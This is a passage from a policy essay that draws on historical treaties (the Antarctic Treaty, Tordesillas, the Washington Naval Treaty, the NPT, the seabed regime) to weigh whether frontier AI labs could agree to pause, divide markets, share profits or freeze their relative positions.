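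CSIS also says the articles depend on one another. The claimants had agreed not to enforce their claims, so they insisted on the bans on military and nuclear activity. Otherwise a rival could have threatened them from land they considered their own.

### Can a lead be frozen like a claim?

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty can stop a new research station from strengthening a territorial claim because sovereignty is a legal status. A lead in AI depends on what a lab's models can do, so a lab that trains a better model during a pause gains an advantage whatever agreement it has signed.

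An agreement could still reduce the reward for preparing for the end of a pause. For example, labs could promise that they wouldn't use chips bought during the pause for frontier training until a year after it ended. Otherwise they would have a strong reason to prepare, as governments have done in Antarctica. *Resurgent geopolitics in Antarctica* (Davis, 2021) reports that Russia has gone from four facilities there to ten, and cites an academic who found that Russia's stated aim, when addressing its domestic audience, was to build a legal basis for a future claim. China opened its fifth station in 2024 and plans a sixth, according to The Standard's *Antarctic talks in Japan*.

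Preparation matters more in AI because computing power keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the follower broke the pause at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If both countries' computing power kept doubling every six months, a follower that waited two years before cheating would need only 5.7 months, even though the gap in capability had not changed. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, so deterring a breach would take more monitoring.

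In Gan's main example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the agreement's value to the two countries after about 19 months. Halving that cost extends the limit to nearly 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. These dates depend on assumed values, but the same mechanism would apply to companies. Labs would probably reach the limit sooner, because they are more alike than Gan's two countries. When Gan gives the follower as much computing power as the leader, the follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

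A longer freeze on labs would therefore need to cover new chips as well as new training runs. That would be a much bigger sacrifice, because labs also need chips to serve their customers.

### Why the Antarctic freeze has lasted

The Week's *Antarctica* quotes Tom Sharpe, a former commander of a Royal Navy icebreaker, who thinks the Antarctic Treaty has survived partly because it is wise and partly because defying it "is hard to do". A government that wanted to fortify part of Antarctica would have to ship in fuel, buildings and people, and other governments would probably notice. A lab already has the data centres, power and staff that a forbidden training run would need, so it could defy a pause with little extra effort.

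Antarctic land was also worth very little in 1959. Nobody was mining it, and the treaty did not affect existing rights on the high seas. AI models, by contrast, already earn billions of dollars.

Later agreements in the region suggest how much this difference matters. In 1991 the parties banned mining, which nobody had started. The ban has no expiry date, according to IPS Journal, although The Week describes it as lasting until 2048. From 2048 any government with a vote can request a conference to review the ban, and a change would need approval from three-quarters of the parties, including every government that had a vote in 1991. If the conference adopted a change but it did not take effect within three years, a government could leave the agreement.

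Governments have found it harder to restrict fishing, an existing industry in Antarctica, than to ban mining, which had not begun there. Fleets catch krill, a small shrimp-like animal, and OSW's *Krill, space and the race for the seventh continent* (2026) identifies marine life as China's main current economic interest in the region. Heilprin (2026), in *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute*, reports that governments left their October meeting without new marine reserves or revised fishing rules. Mining in Antarctica would also be very expensive, so governments gave up less by banning it.

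Similarly, the historian Ryan Musto (2019) argues in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* that the Antarctic Treaty would be a poor model for the Arctic. The treaty kept weapons out of a continent that had none, whereas Russian and American nuclear submarines have patrolled the Arctic for decades.

Labs might therefore find it easier to limit what none of them has built, such as an AI system that designs its successors without human help, than to limit the models they already sell. OpenAI proposed capability thresholds of this kind in November. But the Antarctic Treaty applies south of 60 degrees latitude, which any navigator can find, and nobody has an equally clear way to tell when a model is about to cross a threshold.

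The labs' situation most resembles the Antarctic Treaty in its small number of parties. Twelve governments negotiated the treaty, and fewer than twelve labs train frontier models. The treaty now has 58 parties, and decisions require consensus among the 29 that can vote. The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026) reports that China and Russia blocked stronger protection for the penguins in May.

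Routine reporting has weakened as well. CSIS found that only 10 of the 29 voting governments had filed their annual report in each of the previous ten years, and that China filed none from 2017 to 2022. AI labs have far more to hide than polar research stations, so an agreement between labs could not rely on voluntary reports.

Musto also studied whether the treaty made later agreements easier. At first, American officials liked Antarctica because its isolation meant that limits there would not commit them to limits elsewhere. Some later saw the treaty as a model, and their chief negotiator told Congress that it would provide practical experience of inspections. Diplomats copied some of its language into the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, but the Soviet Union refused unrestricted inspections in space and accepted only reciprocal visits arranged beforehand. If labs started with an easy limit,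 they might get useful practice, but they would have to negotiate inspectors' access again for anything that mattered more to them.

### Lines across the Atlantic and Africa

In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed at Tordesillas to divide the lands that Europeans were reaching by sea, without giving the people who already lived there a say. They chose a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain would have the lands to the west of it and Portugal those to the east.

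Nobody could measure longitude accurately at sea, so nobody knew exactly where the line ran. The treaty also set no boundary on the far side of the world. Spain and Portugal both claimed the Moluccas, spice-producing islands in what is now Indonesia, until Spain gave up its claim for 350,000 ducats in 1529. France and England did not accept the division. Portuguese settlers in Brazil pushed far beyond the line, and Spain accepted most of their gains in 1750.

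Fourteen governments, none of them African, met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885. They agreed that a power taking a new stretch of African coast had to notify the others and maintain enough authority there to protect existing rights. This helped them avoid fighting one another, but a claim on the coast now required officials and soldiers as well as a flag, which gave governments another reason to hurry. Most of Africa's borders came later, from deals between pairs of governments. Europeans controlled about a tenth of Africa in 1870 and about nine-tenths by 1914, though historians disagree about how much the conference sped up the conquest.

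Spheres of this kind require that both sides can recognise the boundary, prefer their share to a fight for the whole, and can keep outsiders away. Suppose OpenAI took medicine and Anthropic took software. The same general-purpose model can serve both fields, and a program that plans hospital appointments belongs to both. Google or DeepSeek could ignore the line, as France and England did. Antitrust law also forbids competitors from dividing markets, and customers in each field would have less choice.

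Even a clear division would do little to reduce the danger. Each lab would still want the most capable general model for its own field, and would still use that model to build the next one. The largely separate American and Chinese markets are some evidence of this. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and Chinese authorities block ChatGPT, yet labs in the two countries still race to improve their models. The division is incomplete, however, because they compete for customers elsewhere.

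### Sharing what nobody owns

The Outer Space Treaty lets every state explore space, including the Moon, but bars states from acquiring any part of it by claim, use or occupation. Governments disagree about whether the ban covers materials extracted from space, and since 2015 American law has let companies keep minerals they extract from asteroids.

The treaty has also not prevented anyone from gaining a dominant position. SpaceX operates most of the working satellites in orbit, although it owns none of the space they travel through. A rule that nobody may own AI capability would likewise leave the leading labs with their chips, power and staff. *Cold War Treaties in a New World* warns that military and commercial pressure could cause the treaty itself to collapse, and finds several of the same pressures in Antarctica.

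The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) goes further by making the minerals of the deep seabed, outside any country's waters, the "common heritage of mankind" and putting them under the International Seabed Authority. IPS Journal calls this an imperfect model under pressure, but values it for giving every state a seat.

The convention has a clever rule for sharing mining sites. A company from a richer country that wants to explore the seabed for metal-rich lumps of rock must propose an area large enough for two mines and split it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then picks one half and reserves it for itself or for developing countries. The company knows the seabed better than the Authority, but it can't gain by making one half worse, because it doesn't know which half it will keep.

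A government could similarly require a lab that builds a very large data centre to set aside part of it for universities or safety research. Chips of the same type are interchangeable, so officials could count out the share and would not need the rule about choosing halves.

The United States, which had some of the leading mining companies, never joined the seabed regime. Ronald Reagan refused to sign the convention in 1982, partly because it would have forced companies to transfer mining technology. Negotiators removed that requirement in 1994, but the Senate has still not approved the treaty. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, without going through the Authority. A leading lab would object to sharing its training methods for similar reasons, and could also argue that someone might misuse them.

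Sharing profits would avoid that danger and could also weaken the motive to race. In the earlier example of the RAND formula, first place was worth 100 and second place 20, and racing was the better choice unless each country lost at least 16 from the shared danger. If the winner had to give 25 to the loser, first place would be worth 75 and second place 45. Mutual caution would then be stable even if each country lost as little as 6 from the shared danger.

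Before agreeing to share profits, a lab would have to believe that the winner would pay the others. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in 2025. A contract between rivals would be harder to cancel than a cap that one company set for itself, though the rivals would need to get it past antitrust regulators.

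The most complete form of sharing would be a single project. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that governments halt dangerous AI development until it can continue without catastrophic risks. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that one of their conditions for ending the halt is a cautious, globally monitored development project. Such a project would have no rival at the frontier, so its members could spend as long on safety as they wanted.

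Finke sees serious problems with the project. Governments would need to coordinate perhaps more closely than ever before, and the project might become more powerful than any one government. If the agreement required a particular country to take part, that country could keep everyone else's limits in force by staying out.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars have also looked to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a model. CERN's members share discoveries that none of them expected to sell. If the AI labs joined a similar arrangement, they would be merging their main business, and their customers would lose the competition that keeps prices down.

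### Five battleships to three

An obvious objection to freezing positions is that it favors whoever is ahead. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows why a weaker party might still accept a freeze and why it might later leave.

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan had all planned expensive battleships. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming ships that each country should scrap. The treaty that followed allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. It allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each, and halted most construction of capital ships for ten years.

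Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that its delegates had permission to accept 60, so Hughes refused to give way.

The governments also argued about which ships already existed. Japan wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that the Americans considered unfinished. Japan kept it, and in return the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two new ones. Labs could have the same argument about a training run that was half finished when a freeze began.

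In return for Japan accepting a smaller fleet, the United States promised not to add fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain promised the same for Hong Kong. Japan accepted similar limits on its outlying islands, and the freeze did not cover Hawaii or Singapore. The freeze helped Japan because an American fleet would have struggled to fight near Japan without a strong base in the region. The United States also had an Atlantic coast to defend. If it kept 40 per cent of its capital ships there, the remaining 315,000 tons would only equal Japan's fleet.

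Japan might have done worse without a treaty, because American industry was far larger and could have outbuilt it. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted the ratio largely for that reason, although his naval adviser, Katō Kanji, fiercely opposed it. A freeze benefits whoever would otherwise lose ground, which may be the party in second or third place. A lab falling behind could have the same reason to sign, while one catching up would want to wait.

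Many Japanese officers never accepted the ratio and treated it as an insult. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the powers built more of them. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended the limits to cruisers and caused such anger in Japan that a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died the next year. As the armed forces gained influence, Japan demanded equality. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. Japan then built the battleship *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

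Two years' notice gave the other navies time to respond, because a battleship took years to build. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. Finke would include a right to withdraw mainly in case a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

### The unequal nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty fixed positions more bluntly. It recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had first tested a bomb in October 1964. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons.

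India tested its first nuclear device in 1974 and has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In 1998 an adviser to its prime minister called the system "nuclear apartheid". Pakistan and Israel also stayed out. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, though Finke notes that many members do not recognise the withdrawal.

The other members received access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith. The United States and Russia have dismantled most of their Cold War stockpiles, but none of the five has given up its weapons. A newer treaty bans nuclear weapons altogether, but none of the 95 signatories Finke counts has any.

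Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although its terms are unequal. Many did not want a bomb, and some relied on an ally that had one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the treaty and its inspectorate, the IAEA, one of the clearest historical analogues for governing advanced AI.

If labs copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, those with frontier models on that day could keep them, and the others would promise not to build any. In return, the others might get cheap access to the leaders' models and a promise from the leaders to slow down. Most countries could do without a bomb, but a company such as Cohere or Mistral exists to build models. It would need much better compensation, and it would have little power to make the leaders keep their promise.

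### Do safety limits protect the leading labs?

China would have reason to ask the same question. In an essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Amir doubts that Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. Critics within the United States say the labs' safety proposals would protect the labs themselves.

Limits affect the leader in different ways. Suppose Lab A has a million chips, and Lab B has 600,000 and is six months behind.

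| Limit | Effect on Lab A's lead | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody trains a new model** | It stays the same | Lab B |
| **Nobody goes beyond Lab A's present level** | It shrinks as Lab B catches up | Lab A |
| **Each lab keeps the chips it has** | Lab A keeps a 5:3 advantage in computing | Lab B |
| **No lab may train with more than 600,000 chips** | Lab A loses its advantage in computing | Lab A |

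The objection that limits protect incumbents is strong against the first and third limits and weak against the other two. Even under the second limit, followers might catch up only slowly. In Gan's model, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader's advances, which help less as the gap closes.

The labs' actual proposals would also have mixed effects on their positions. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only after it trains a model that advances the frontier. If the longer wait that Amodei wants in law worked the same way, it would delay the leader and let a follower catch up. Audits and evaluations would favour larger companies, because their cost does not shrink with the company. If they cost $20 million a year, a lab with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent.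 If Congress turned the terms of the White House Accord into law, the companies that signed it would also have a head start, because they would already have the required teams and auditors.

Lawmakers can exempt small developers from those costs, but they would have to decide when the exemption ends. A lab behind the leaders would lose it around the time it became a serious competitor, and a small lab with a dangerous model could qualify for it if it depended only on revenue.

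The Antarctic Treaty has a similar problem, because it favours its founders. The original 12 governments have a permanent vote, whereas a later member gets one only if it has a substantial research programme and every existing voter consents. In May 2026 the voters failed to agree on giving votes to Canada, Belarus and Turkey, as *La Conférence internationale sur l’Antarctique s’achève sur de nombreux désaccords* reports. Any competition regulator would be right to suspect a council of labs that admitted newcomers only by unanimous vote. A public body with no stake in the market would be a better judge of who may join.

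The best reply to the charge is that followers may do even worse in a race. In the earlier example of two unequal labs, the leader expected 8 from racing and the follower 2, while joint restraint was worth 12 in total. A freeze that gave the leader 9 and the follower 3 would keep the leader ahead and leave both better off than racing. In the same example, the leader would prefer even an equal split to racing if the risk of disaster were large enough.

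This reply holds only if the danger is real and the follower is unlikely to win. Bellamy's institute, about six months behind by his own estimate, might reasonably think it could still catch up. The leading labs could make a freeze easier to accept by giving followers something they value, as the United States did when it agreed not to fortify Guam. They might offer guaranteed access to their models at a regulated price, or accept a lower limit on their own computing until others had caught up.
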